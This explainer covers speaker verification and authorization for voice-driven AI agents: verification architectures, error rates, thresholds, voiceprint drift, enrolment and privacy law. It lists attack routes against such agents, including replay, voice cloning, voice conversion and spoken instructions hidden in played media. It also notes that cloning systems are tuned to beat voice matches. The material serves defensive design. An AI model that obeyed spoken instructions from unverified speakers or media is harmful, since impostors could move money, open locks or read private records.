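# How voice-driven AI agents should verify who is instructing them

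## From a spoken request to an authorized action

A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken requests and can act on them through tools such as payments, messages, locks or databases. Its principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow, within set limits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, names three kinds: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. Other people may take part in a conversation without being principals. The model should treat instructions inside a document or a search result as information, and need not obey them.

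In a typed conversation, software can mark whether text comes from the operator, the user or a document. But a microphone picks up the owner, a visitor and a television as one stream of sound, so a voice agent needs to work out whose words it has heard before treating them as an order. That involves authentication (establishing that the speaker is who they claim to be) and authorization (deciding whether that person may order this action).

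### Two designs, and what each does with the voice

In the older design, called a cascade, speech recognition turns sound into text, a language model works on the text, and speech synthesis reads out the reply. *Homebot* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source home assistant of this type. While idle, the assistant listens only for a wake word. When it hears one, it plays a short acknowledgement, opens a new session and starts transcribing. It sends the finished transcript to the language model, along with the session's history and the definitions of all registered tools. If the model responds with a tool call, the software checks that the tool exists and that the parameters fit its specification. It then runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which can call another tool or compose the spoken answer.

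Nothing in that loop depends on who spoke, because "unlock the door" is the same text whoever says it. Homebot can optionally identify the speaker by computing a numerical representation of the voice and comparing it with samples from enrolled family members. If the best match scores above a threshold, Homebot labels the request with that person; otherwise it labels the request "guest". It then adds the label to the language model's context. In the design that Ye and colleagues describe, the label does not remove any of the model's tools, so only the model's judgement can stop it from acting on a guest's request.

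*Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) tests how much an agent loses when it receives only a transcript. In the test, up to ten people share one agent, talk about the same topics and report different facts. One of them then asks something like "What hobbies did I practice?" A text model answered 24% of the questions correctly from transcripts alone and 72% when every turn carried the speaker's true label. Supplying a compact representation of the voice beside each turn gave 70%, as did text labels from software that groups similar voices. Attributing the relevant turns to the wrong people reduced accuracy to 3%, so the model relies on the speaker information it receives even when that information is wrong. The dialogues were synthetic and the test concerned memory, not permission, but a wrong label would presumably cause similar errors when someone asks for a bank balance.

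*Speaker Attributed Automatic Speech Recognition Using Speech Aware LLMS* (2026) describes a speech model that writes tags such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" into its transcripts. An agent can tell from these tags that two people spoke, but not whether either of them is the account holder.

The newer design gives the audio directly to a single model, which interprets the speech, chooses tools and replies aloud. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes this design alongside the cascade and a hybrid, in which a model called GPT-Live listens and talks at the same time and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend.

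A model that takes audio directly receives pitch, accent and timbre, but in measurements so far it has been poor at using them to tell people apart. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on whether pairs of celebrity recordings came from the same person. The measure was equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances (letting in the wrong person) and false rejections (turning away the right one) are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50%. On the standard list of pairs, the models ranged from about 23%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model, to 45%, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A small network built only for speaker verification, the task of comparing a voice with a stored sample, scored 0.89%. Four of the six models named the speaker's gender correctly more than 90% of the time, so they could detect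 coarse traits even though they were poor at telling speakers apart. The method may explain part of the gap between the six models and the small network, because the models were asked for confidence scores from 0 to 100 and used at most 16 different values.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, avoided that problem by reading the models' internal probabilities for "yes" and "no". Without extra training, the best of three open models still had an EER of 32%. Training lowered that to a respectable 4.37%, but on a different collection of recordings the trained model's EER was 16.7%, and at its default threshold it judged about 65% of the pairs from different speakers to be the same person. A door lock relying on that answer would admit most strangers. Neither team tested GPT-Live, so the newest commercial systems may do better than these figures suggest.

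One explanation is that many audio models work internally much like a cascade. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, paired three open audio models with cascades built on the same language models. When one of them, Ultravox, and its matched cascade both erred in sorting news stories by topic, they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. On recognising emotion in dialogue, where tone of voice ought to help, the three audio models scored between 30% and 44%, against 52% for the strongest cascade. Billa did not test speaker identity, but *Inherited Heads* (2026) tested something closer to it. When asked what one particular speaker talked about, audio models picked the right speaker on 6 to 16% of trials, slightly worse than guessing. Yet the researchers could steer three such models to a chosen speaker on 81 to 95% of trials by intervening on a hundred of their attention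 heads, the components that route information between parts of the input, so the models evidently can follow a speaker even though they mostly fail to when asked.

A developer may also have suppressed the ability on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists speaker identification among the risks the company evaluated. According to a passage from the card that ConductAtlas reproduces, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify people by voice.

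For now, an agent of either design needs a dedicated speaker-verification component to know who is speaking. This component can be combined with a language model. Thebaud and colleagues fed the specialised network's voice representations into a small language model, trained it to use them, and achieved an EER of 1.87%. The agent also needs something outside the model to decide what the verification result permits. In its GPT-Live documentation, OpenAI expects the developer's application to check permissions and obtain any required confirmations. Such checks are easier to add in a cascade, because the developer can inspect the text between stages. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), recommends an explicit authorization boundary for consequential actions even where one model handles perception, reasoning and speech.

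### Four questions about every request

Before a voice agent acts, it (or the software around it) has to settle four things:

- **Who spoke?** The agent must attribute the words to one of the voices it can hear, which may belong to nobody it knows.
- **Were they addressing the agent?** People in a room mostly talk to each other.
- **Are they who they claim to be?** A close match with an enrolled voice is evidence of identity, but a recording of that voice would match too.
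- **May they order this action?** The answer depends on the person and on what they ask for.

Each can fail even when the others succeed. IBTimes UK's *Amazon is teaching Alexa to distinguish between users by their voice* reported that early Alexa speakers often replied when a television advert in the room mentioned the assistant's name, which is an error in detecting whether speech is addressed to the assistant. Continuous listening makes such errors harder to contain. A system with a wake word has to determine whether it is being addressed once per activation, whereas the models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) listen throughout and decide from moment to moment whether to respond.

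A request can be unauthorized even when the voice is genuine. As Xu and colleagues write in their survey, "Recognition is evidence about who spoke; it is not authorization to act." Fortune (2017) reported that Megan Neitzel's six-year-old daughter ordered an expensive doll house and a four-pound tin of cookies through Alexa, which Neitzel discovered when the order arrived. A flawless voice match would have correctly identified the girl as a member of the household.

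Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, an October 2026 survey of security in audio agents, turn these dependencies into a formula. Let $x$ be the audio and $c$ the context of the interaction. A function $G$ infers the source of the speech, $\hat{s}$, and its intended addressee, $\hat{d}$. A policy $P$ then grants (1) or denies (0) the requested operation $u$:

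$$(\hat{s}, \hat{d}) = G(x, c), \qquad \hat{a} = P(\hat{s}, \hat{d}, u, c), \qquad a^* = P(s^*, d^*, u, c)$$

Here $s^*$ and $d^*$ are the true source and addressee, and $a^*$ is the decision the policy would produce if given those true values. A security failure occurs when $\hat{a} = 1$ and $a^* = 0$, meaning the system grants an action that the policy would have denied given the true source and addressee.

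Under this definition, mistaken identity counts as a security failure only if it changes the agent's decision. If the agent confuses one parent with the other and turns on the kitchen light, the policy would have granted the request anyway. Wrongful refusals ($\hat{a} = 0$, $a^* = 1$) are not security failures either, though they are a real problem for the person the agent turns away.

The definition also takes the policy as given. Suppose the Neitzels' speaker accepted orders from any voice in the house. Then the policy allowed the girl's order, $\hat{a}$ and $a^*$ were both 1, and there is no failure under the formula. The fault was in the policy, and better voice recognition would not have fixed it. The definition also assumes that $G$ returns a single best guess. Real verifiers produce scores, and a policy that receives only a name cannot require more proof when the score is marginal.

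### Three settings

Principals, and what an impostor stands to gain, differ a good deal from one deployment to another.

On a **shared home speaker**, the principals are the person who set up the device and the household members that person lets in. Guests have less authority. Google's Voice Match compares speech with a stored model of each enrolled voice. Google gives a matched speaker personal results and treats everyone else as a guest. The separation is looser for entertainment. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, a guest who asks for music gets it from the account of the first person who enrolled. Android Central's *Google Home kicks off a Gemini-backed 'Voice Assistant' test for Android* describes a preview with a simpler policy, in which the household chose between "Everyone" and "Require Voice Match".

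An impostor at home could hear the family's calendars, spend its money and operate its connected devices. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to limit voice orders to recognised household members, but notes that the limit doesn't cover Amazon Pay transactions or digital purchases such as Kindle books. Spending by voice is probably growing. In early testing of Amazon's newer assistant, customers completed three times more purchases by voice, according to PPC Land.

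A **personal assistant on a phone** normally has one user, the owner, and the company behind the app is the operator. People at the next table or on the other end of a speakerphone call have no authority to instruct it. An impostor could reach whatever the owner has connected, which may include messages, files and payments, and such assistants are becoming able to do more. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes how GPT-Live, the default voice model in ChatGPT, can hand actions to the other models and tools that a developer pairs with it. According to Google, one account-level Voice Match serves both "Hey Google" on an Android phone and personal results on a home speaker. An imitation that works on one device would therefore be worth trying on the other.

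A **company's telephone agent** answers to the company, which sets its rules, and to each customer, who has rights only over their own account. When a call begins, the agent does not know who is calling. The survey by Xu and colleagues cites the vendor Yuma, whose agent identifies a caller, retrieves the order, obtains a spoken confirmation and then carries out address changes, cancellations, refunds or subscription updates. This description comes from the vendor and includes no independent measure of how often the agent authorizes the right person. An impostor could redirect a parcel, collect a refund or hear a customer's records. The spoken confirmation guards against mishearing but offers little protection against impostors, because the "yes" comes from the same unverified voice as the request.

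### How the wrong voice arrives

Six routes account for most of the trouble:

- **Live impostor:** a person speaks in their own voice, or mimics someone else's, and claims to be a principal.
- **Replay:** an attacker records a principal speaking and plays the recording to the agent.
- **Voice clone:** software generates new sentences in a principal's voice from a sample of it.
- **Voice conversion:** software transforms an attacker's speech so that it sounds like the principal, while the attacker chooses the words.
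- **Bystander:** someone within range of the microphone says something that the agent wrongly takes as part of the principal's request.
- **Speech inside played media:** a broadcast, video or voice message contains words that the agent treats as an instruction.

Replay, cloning and conversion are forms of spoofing, which means presenting recorded or artificial speech as a particular person's live voice. Like a live impostor, they make the agent infer the wrong source $\hat{s}$. A bystander can make it infer either the wrong source or the wrong addressee. Played media raises a further difficulty because the agent may need to process the words without obeying them, as when its owner asks for a summary of a voice message.

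Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. Wang and colleagues found little work that evaluates source, addressee, authority and the resulting action together in one audio agent. Xu and colleagues found no spoken test that combines denied, outdated, ambiguous and revoked permissions while counting both unsafe actions and correct refusals. The error rate of a voice matcher or spoofing detector therefore describes only one input to $P$, so a low rate doesn't show how often the whole system grants requests it should refuse.

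## How speaker verification decides whether two voices match

Speaker verification turns each recording into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold. Because the score measures only similarity, a good clone of the enrolled voice can pass. Some systems therefore combine the score with a spoofing detector's output.

### From speech to a similarity score

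During enrolment, a person supplies one or more speech samples, which the system converts into a numerical representation and stores as a voiceprint. When somebody later claims to be that person, the system converts the new speech in the same way and compares the result with the voiceprint.

A neural network converts each voice clip into a single vector called a speaker embedding. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) describes one of the most accurate small networks for this. Software first cuts the audio into 25-millisecond slices, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures each slice's energy in 80 frequency bands. The network combines these measurements into more abstract features. A pooling layer then condenses the features from the whole clip, whatever its length, into the embedding.

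Yakovlev and Okhotnikov trained the network on VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity speech, to produce similar vectors for clips of the same person and dissimilar vectors for clips of different people. They added noise and echo to the clips so that the vectors would depend less on recording conditions. A trained network can produce vectors for voices outside its training data, so enrolling a new user requires no retraining.

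The usual comparison is cosine similarity. If $e$ is the embedding of the new speech and $c$ is the voiceprint, the score is

$$s = \frac{e \cdot c}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The meaning of a score depends on the network, and it is not a percentage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, set thresholds for two networks so that each would accept about 2% of impostors. The threshold was 0.475 for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network from 2020, and 0.613 for ReDimNet2. A developer who swaps one network for another must therefore set a new threshold.

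Older systems did the same job with explicit statistical models. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers fitted a "universal background model" to speech from many people, then derived a model of each enrolled speaker from it. A later method, the i-vector, compressed a speaker's characteristics into a short vector. These systems performed poorly when there was noise or when a person's way of speaking changed. Neural networks have largely replaced them over the past decade.

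### From a score to a decision

Calibration gives the score a meaning that doesn't depend on the network. The developer collects scores from pairs of recordings whose speakers are known, and fits a function that converts any score into a likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR}(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{same speaker})}{p(s \mid \text{different speakers})}$$

A score $s$ is commonly converted to a likelihood ratio with a straight line, $\log \mathrm{LR}(s) = as + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are estimated from the labelled pairs. A ratio of 50 means that the score is 50 times as likely if one person made both recordings as if two people did. The probability that the caller is genuine also depends on what share of callers are genuine. If 5% are, a ratio of 50 raises the probability to about 72%. If only 1% are, the same ratio raises it to about 34%.

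Any threshold $\theta$ produces two error rates:

$$P_{\text{fa}}(\theta) = \frac{\text{different-speaker pairs scoring at least } \theta}{\text{all different-speaker pairs}}$$

$$P_{\text{miss}}(\theta) = \frac{\text{same-speaker pairs scoring below } \theta}{\text{all same-speaker pairs}}$$

These are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Work on biometrics, such as *Fair-Gate* (2026), often calls them the false match rate and the false non-match rate. The detection cost combines them:

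$$D(\theta) = \pi \, C_{\text{miss}} \, P_{\text{miss}}(\theta) + (1 - \pi) \, C_{\text{fa}} \, P_{\text{fa}}(\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of claims that are genuine, and the two $C$ terms are the costs of each kind of error.

Suppose a developer has ten same-speaker pairs, which score 0.82, 0.76, 0.71, 0.68, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.33. Ten different-speaker pairs score 0.55, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.01. Moving the threshold has these effects, with both costs equal to 1 except in the last column:

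| Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances | Cost if 5% of claims are genuine | Cost if 95% are genuine | Cost if 95% are genuine and $C_{\text{fa}} = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 0.290 | 0.110 | 0.845 |
| 0.42 | 2 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.690 |
| 0.60 | 5 in 10 | 0 in 10 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

The EER is 20%, at a threshold of 0.42, yet 0.42 is never the cheapest of the three. A family speaker hears mostly genuine users, so the lenient threshold is best for playing music. If the same speaker can send money, a false acceptance costs far more and the strict threshold wins. (Ten pairs are far too few to show that 0.60 keeps impostors out. Real tests use thousands or millions.)

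With calibrated scores, the developer can calculate the best threshold instead of searching for it. The system should accept when the likelihood ratio exceeds

$$\beta = \frac{(1 - \pi) \, C_{\text{fa}}}{\pi \, C_{\text{miss}}}$$

*The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022), which reports a test run by the US standards agency, applied this rule with equal costs and genuine shares of 1% and 5%. These give $\beta$ values of 99 and 19, so a likelihood ratio of 50 would fail at the 1% share and pass at the 5% share. Dividing the cost by $\pi \, C_{\text{miss}}$ gives $P_{\text{miss}} + \beta P_{\text{fa}}$, the form in *LEAP System for SRE19 CTS Challenge* (2020). On this scale, a system that rejects everybody has a cost of 1.

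An EER alone doesn't show how a system compares with that benchmark. Li and colleagues' trained audio language model had an EER of 16.7% on the Chinese test set CN-Celeb, as noted above, but its minimum cost there was 0.984, barely better than refusing every caller. Plain accuracy would be even more misleading. In that test, 99.49% of the pairs came from different speakers, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 99.49% accurate.

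Both the EER and the minimum cost also use a threshold chosen after the scores and correct answers are known, whereas a deployed agent has to fix its threshold beforehand. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) note in *InterBias-SV* that their EERs do not directly measure the risk at a fixed production threshold. NIST's evaluation reported both the minimum cost and the "actual" cost at a threshold fixed in advance, and the difference shows how much poor calibration raises the cost.

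### Error rates on test sets

Most researchers report results on VoxCeleb1-O, a set of celebrity recordings, where the best systems now make errors on well under 1% of pairs. Three studies from 2026 show that error rates rise sharply on other recordings. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 public systems on 9.15 million pairs covering 11 kinds of conditions. Zhang and colleagues used SMIIP-TV, a set of repeated recordings of 373 people. In *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, Gautam (2026) tested brief turns from live calls to a telephone agent.

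| Test set | Speech | System | EER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1-O | Celebrities in online media | W2V-BERT 2.0 | 0.14% | Yakovlev and Okhotnikov |
| VoxCeleb1-O | Celebrities in online media | ReDimNet2-B6 | 0.29% | Yakovlev and Okhotnikov |
| VoxCeleb1-H | Same, with harder pairs | ReDimNet2-B6 | 0.99% | Yakovlev and Okhotnikov |
| VOiCES | Noisy, echoing rooms | ReDimNet2-B6 | 3.13% | Yakovlev and Okhotnikov |
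| SMIIP-TV | Everyday recordings within a day of enrolment | ReDimNet2-B6 | 3.34% | Zhang and colleagues |
| OpenSVBench | Average over 11 kinds of conditions | W2V-BERT 2.0 | 9.96% | Shangguan and colleagues |
| Live agent calls | Turns of up to about one second | TitaNet-Small | 30.57% | Gautam |

Small changes in method also affect error rates. *ReDimNet2+* (2026) measured an error rate of 1.60% for a public ReDimNet2 model on the easiest VoxCeleb1 list, using four-second clips. That is worse than any version in Yakovlev and Okhotnikov's table, which ranges from 0.29% to 1.04% on full-length recordings. A further round of fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.44%, or to 0.35% when that round started from a model trained on more varied speech.

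A buyer who sees "99.7% accurate" in a brochure should ask which recordings the system was tested on. The lower rows of the table apply to an agent that hears three-word commands across a kitchen.

### What weakens a match

**Short commands** are the most obvious source of errors, because a vector computed from half a second of speech depends heavily on which sounds the person made. Across the 18 systems in OpenSVBench, the average EER on short VoxCeleb clips was 31.2% at half a second and 4.7% at three seconds. On CN-Celeb it fell only from 36.1% to 15.6%, so the benefit of waiting for more speech depends on the material.

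Training on short clips also helps. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reduced the EER on one-second clips from roughly 18% to 8.3%. Most of the reduction came from retraining on short segments, and the rest came from supplementing the clip with features from a stored archive.

Gautam's results are the closest to what a telephone agent faces. In these calls, the software had to decide whether each short turn came from the caller or from somebody in the background. TitaNet-Small, the best network on live traffic, wrongly accepted an estimated 1,350 of about 4,400 turns that were not the caller's, and wrongly rejected 2,030 of the caller's 6,660. Cutting every turn to 700 milliseconds made most of the networks worse by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. Gautam scored each turn separately and left combining scores over several turns of one call for future work, though it would presumably help a good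 deal.

Noise makes matching harder, and removing it can make matching harder still. When Gautam passed recorded calls through DeepFilterNet, a noise remover, the EER of the four usable networks rose by 2.0 to 4.9 percentage points. Noise removers are designed to make speech pleasant and intelligible, and they remove fine detail that distinguishes one voice from another. Gautam recommends splitting the audio at the microphone, so that speech recognition receives the cleaned version and speaker verification receives the original. A second person talking at the same time is a more serious problem. In recordings of dinner parties, the average EER in OpenSVBench was about 15% with light overlap and 30% with heavy overlap.

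**Distance, microphones and telephone codecs** (the compression that phone networks apply) change a voice before it reaches the software. In OpenSVBench, average EERs were between 15% and 18% both for recordings made at a distance and for those made on different devices. In Gautam's study, ECAPA-TDNN had an error rate of 29.8% on a benchmark of recorded calls but 51.3%, no better than guessing, on live traffic. Gautam attributes the increase to channel and codec effects. That explanation is incomplete, because the benchmark also consisted of real calls, and ECAPA-TDNN's near-zero threshold on live traffic could equally be due to a fault in how it was run. Either way, a developer who relied on the benchmark would have deployed a verifier that did not work on live calls.

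Kamel and colleagues tested whether these problems add up when they occur together by comparing the error under two combined conditions with the sum of their separate effects. For networks trained on speaker recognition, the average difference was below one percentage point. Some individual cases differed by much more, and for one combination of emotion and noise, the error was 13.9 points higher than the sum. The researchers caution that parts of their data, including the identity of some models, remain unverified.

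**Illness and emotion** alter the voice itself. In the same set of experiments, the average EER was 31.8% on speech from people with dysarthria, a difficulty controlling the muscles used for speaking. This figure does not isolate the effect of the disorder, because it includes five general speech models that were not trained to tell speakers apart and did poorly on everything, and because the healthy comparison speech came from a different collection of recordings. The comparison for emotion is clearer. The average EER was 8.3% when actors spoke neutrally in both recordings, and 25.6% when they enrolled in a neutral voice and then sounded fearful. A customer who has just discovered a theft may well sound more fearful than neutral.

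Zhang and colleagues also replayed recordings in which people were sleepy, eating, hoarse or exercising. ECAPA-TDNN was worse at telling speakers apart in these recordings than under any of the other five kinds of change they tried.

**Time** erodes a match within weeks. Zhang and colleagues kept each person's first recording as the voiceprint, fixed the threshold so that about 2% of impostors would pass, and then tested later recordings. The share of genuine attempts that the system rejected rose steadily:

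| Time since enrolment | ECAPA-TDNN | ReDimNet2-B6 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 29.8% | 5.2% |
| 60 to 100 days | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| About 1 year | 55.5% | 13.0% |

For ECAPA-TDNN, the EER rose far less over the same year, from 9.7% to 14.1%, which shows that an EER can hide changes in error rates at a fixed threshold. The older network accepted slightly fewer impostors over time, so the added errors were rejections of genuine users. Some of the increase came from changes in people's rooms, health and mood rather than from ageing. Limiting the test to quiet bedroom recordings of people in a normal state roughly halved the early rejections, but they still rose from 16.4% to 29.7% over 60 to 100 days.

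**Accents and groups** affect both the score and its calibration. Accented and dialect speech was the second hardest category in OpenSVBench, with an average EER of 24.8%, and even the strongest systems had EERs of 20% to 22%. Training on accented or dialect speech helps only when the speech being verified is similar. One network trained on the Chinese 3D-Speaker collection had an EER of 12.0% on that collection's dialects and 28.9% on English accents from around the world.

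Differences between women and men are less consistent. Kamel and colleagues found an average gap of 0.9 percentage points on clean speech and between 1.2 and 4.9 points with added noise or chatter, but the direction varied between models. The noisy tests used about a ninth as many comparisons as the clean ones, and small samples exaggerate such gaps.

A shared threshold can itself create a disparity. *SVEva Fair* (2021) set one network's threshold to suit all speakers and found that it worked worse than average for most groups of women. For British women and for Indian women and men, at least one of the two error rates was markedly worse. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that calibration can deteriorate sharply for under-represented accents even when the network still tells those speakers apart well. A likelihood ratio of 50 would then overstate or understate the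 strength of the evidence for those speakers.

*Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) recommends separate thresholds for groups or for individuals. Individual thresholds seem better for a voice agent. The caller has already claimed an identity, so the agent can look up the threshold stored with that voiceprint without having to guess the caller's accent or sex. However, setting a reliable threshold for each person takes several voice samples, which makes enrolment longer.

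### How updating a voiceprint can admit the wrong person

If voices drift, the natural solution is to update the voiceprint with each new match. Zhang and colleagues tested this in an agent that keeps a separate memory for each of the people who share it. The agent has no enrolment step. It embeds each spoken turn and compares it with its existing profiles. If the best cosine score is at least 0.489, it files the turn under that profile, and otherwise it opens a new one. When someone asks a personal question, the agent matches the voice again and searches only the memories in the matching profile.

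The researchers took ten long written conversations, each between two people, and voiced them with three pairs of synthetic voices, producing 17,646 turns. They rewrote questions so that the answer depended on who was asking. For example, "What did Caroline research?" became "What did I research?" There were 4,113 such questions. The researchers also made a second version of the conversations that simulated different rooms, microphones and noise from session to session, but they kept the question audio clean.

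They compared four ways of maintaining a profile. The simplest keeps only the first embedding. Another averages in every turn that the agent files under the profile. If the current voiceprint $c$ is the average of $n$ turns, a new turn with embedding $e$ changes it to $(nc + e)/(n + 1)$. A stricter version does this only when the score reaches 0.58. The last stores every accepted embedding and compares new speech with the closest few.

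| Rule | Questions opened to the wrong person's memory | Questions refused | Correct answers, clean speech | Correct answers, varied recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first embedding | 0 | 29 | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Update after every match | 115 | 5 | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| Update only at 0.58 or above | 0 | 3 | 75.3% | 71.8% |
| Keep every accepted embedding | 116 | 4 | 73.6% | 72.4% |

The counts in the two middle columns are for clean speech. With varied recordings, the numbers of wrong authorizations were almost identical, at 1, 115, 0 and 116.

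Loose updating fails because one mistake makes the next more likely. If the agent files a turn by Gina under Jon's profile, the profile's average moves towards Gina's voice, and her next turn scores higher against it. Raising the threshold for updates prevents this. There were 115 wrong authorizations with the threshold at 0.50, 32 at 0.54, and none between 0.58 and 0.70. Measuring answer quality alone would not have revealed the problem, because on varied recordings the rule with the most correct answers also opened somebody else's memory 116 times.

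When the researchers interleaved two conversations so that the agent had four voices to track, keeping the first embedding was no longer safe. It led to 18 wrong authorizations in 1,371 questions, while the strict update rule still led to none. When separate software first grouped the turns of each session by speaker, wrong authorizations on the 4,113 clean questions rose to between 272 and 274, whichever rule the agent used.

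Turn length mattered mainly when recording conditions varied. With the strict rule and clean speech, the agent correctly filed 98.2% of turns lasting one to two seconds and 99.7% of longer turns. With varied recordings, it correctly filed 77.4% and 99.1%. There were only 382 short turns in the clean speech and 252 in the varied recordings, and too few turns under one second to support any conclusion.

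Zero wrong authorizations is a good result for a memory system but weak evidence of security. The voices were synthetic, and the researchers had picked ones that sounded distinct using ECAPA-TDNN, the same network they were testing. Everyone who asked a question had taken part in the conversations, so the test included no strangers or impostors. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the method for security-critical authentication.

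### Models that explain a match in words

A rejected customer can't tell from a cosine score why they were rejected. In *SpeakerLLM*, Nam, Heo and colleagues (2026) trained an audio language model to explain its decisions. The model compares two recordings and writes a three-part report that describes the noise and echo in each recording, states whether the speakers' apparent sex, age, region and voice quality agree, and gives a verdict of "same" or "different". The training data included different people with similar profiles and individual speakers whose profiles seemed to differ between recordings, so that the model would not equate a similar profile with the same person.

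On VoxCeleb1-O, SpeakerLLM was right 97.1% of the time. It accepted 4.8% of different-speaker pairs as matches and rejected 1.0% of same-speaker pairs. Three general audio models, asked for a short verdict, were right between 54% and 65% of the time. SpeakerLLM gets its voice information from ReDimNet-B3, an existing speaker-verification network. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov report an equal error rate of 0.50% for that network on the same test, using only a cosine score. The set-ups are not identical, but adding the language model seems to have increased errors about sixfold. When two different people had similar profiles, SpeakerLLM judged them to be the same person 20% of the time.

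The explanations are less reliable than the verdicts. About 73% of the individual statements comparing the two profiles agreed with the reference labels. The model's overall summary of the profile evidence agreed 64% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the most common answer. Nam and colleagues also do not claim that the evidence in the report produced the verdict, so a customer could receive a fluent reason unrelated to the rejection.

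SpeakerLLM outputs a word, not a numerical score, so a developer can't set a stricter threshold for a bank transfer. Nam and colleagues say this is why they report accuracy but not equal error rate (EER), and they suggest connecting the model to a calibrated scoring system when an application needs a threshold.

General audio models also performed poorly in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (2025), where two untrained models scored between 47% and 74%. However, the threat survey by Kamel and colleagues states that models tuned on difficult pairs now match or beat conventional systems in some tests on short speech. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model call ECAPA-TDNN as a tool. On a benchmark of conversations among several speakers, this combination verified speakers with 79.4% accuracy, against 75% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model working alone. At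 finding which speaker had said something, it scored 96.6% against 69%.

For an agent that controls money or locks, it makes sense to let the scoring system decide whether two voices match. The language model should, at most, describe the recording conditions, for example by saying "there was a lot of noise, please try again".

### Enrolment, leaks and the law

Speaker verification compares each voice with the first sample, so it is only as trustworthy as the process that accepted that sample. In the calls that Gautam studied, the system builds the voiceprint from the first 15 seconds. That is adequate for ignoring a television in the background later, but if an impostor opens the call, the system enrolls the impostor, whose voice will then match. The profiles in Zhang and colleagues' agent have the same limitation, since they show that the same voice has returned but not whose it is.

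Tying a voiceprint to an account therefore needs evidence from outside the audio. On a home speaker, an existing account holder can vouch for a new member in person. A bank can enrol customers in a branch or after they log in on a registered phone. Replacing a voiceprint should require the same proof as creating one, because otherwise an attacker who can't match the old voiceprint can ask for a new one.

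Storing extra samples of a person's voice helps with drift but carries a small risk, because at a fixed threshold each added sample gives a stranger one more chance to match. Homebot, the home assistant that Ye and colleagues built, can store several samples per person and use whichever is closest to the new speech. ITU's *Telebiometric authentication using speaker recognition* (2026), a technical standard from the UN's telecommunications agency, covers voice assistants among other deployments and sets out threats and countermeasures for each step from the presentation of speech to the decision.

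A bank can replace a customer's stolen password or card, but not their voice. If voiceprints leak, the bank can switch to a different network, which produces different vectors and makes the stolen ones useless for direct comparison. But anyone with a recording of the customer can still produce speech that resembles the new voiceprint, because the voice itself hasn't changed. The stolen vectors also reveal personal information, since, as Gautam notes, simple methods can recover a speaker's sex and language from an embedding.

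The Illinois legislature cited this permanence as a reason for the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which explicitly covers voiceprints. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which may be electronic. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the voiceprint once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last interaction, whichever comes first. It may not sell voiceprints. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, although a 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. The Act exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy law, so it does not cover many banks' telephone agents.

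In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. For a commercial voice agent, the obvious exception is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, so in practice the company must offer customers another way to prove who they are. It must also protect the voiceprint appropriately, keep it no longer than its purpose requires, and delete it if the customer withdraws consent and no other legal ground applies. After a breach, the company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

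These rules are hard to reconcile with an agent that learns voices automatically. An agent that opens a profile for every unfamiliar speaker would store voiceprints of people who hadn't consented, such as dinner guests. A request to erase one person's data could also easily leave some of it behind, because one speaker may have several profiles. In Zhang and colleagues' varied recordings, the agent that kept only first embeddings created 410 profiles instead of 60.

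## How replayed and cloned voices pass a voice match

A speaker verifier accepts any audio whose embedding is close enough to the voiceprint. Developers of voice-cloning software try to produce such audio, and they usually use a speaker verifier to measure how well they have done. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes the standard test, which scores a clone by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the real sample's. A cloning system that improves on this test also gets better at passing a voice match.

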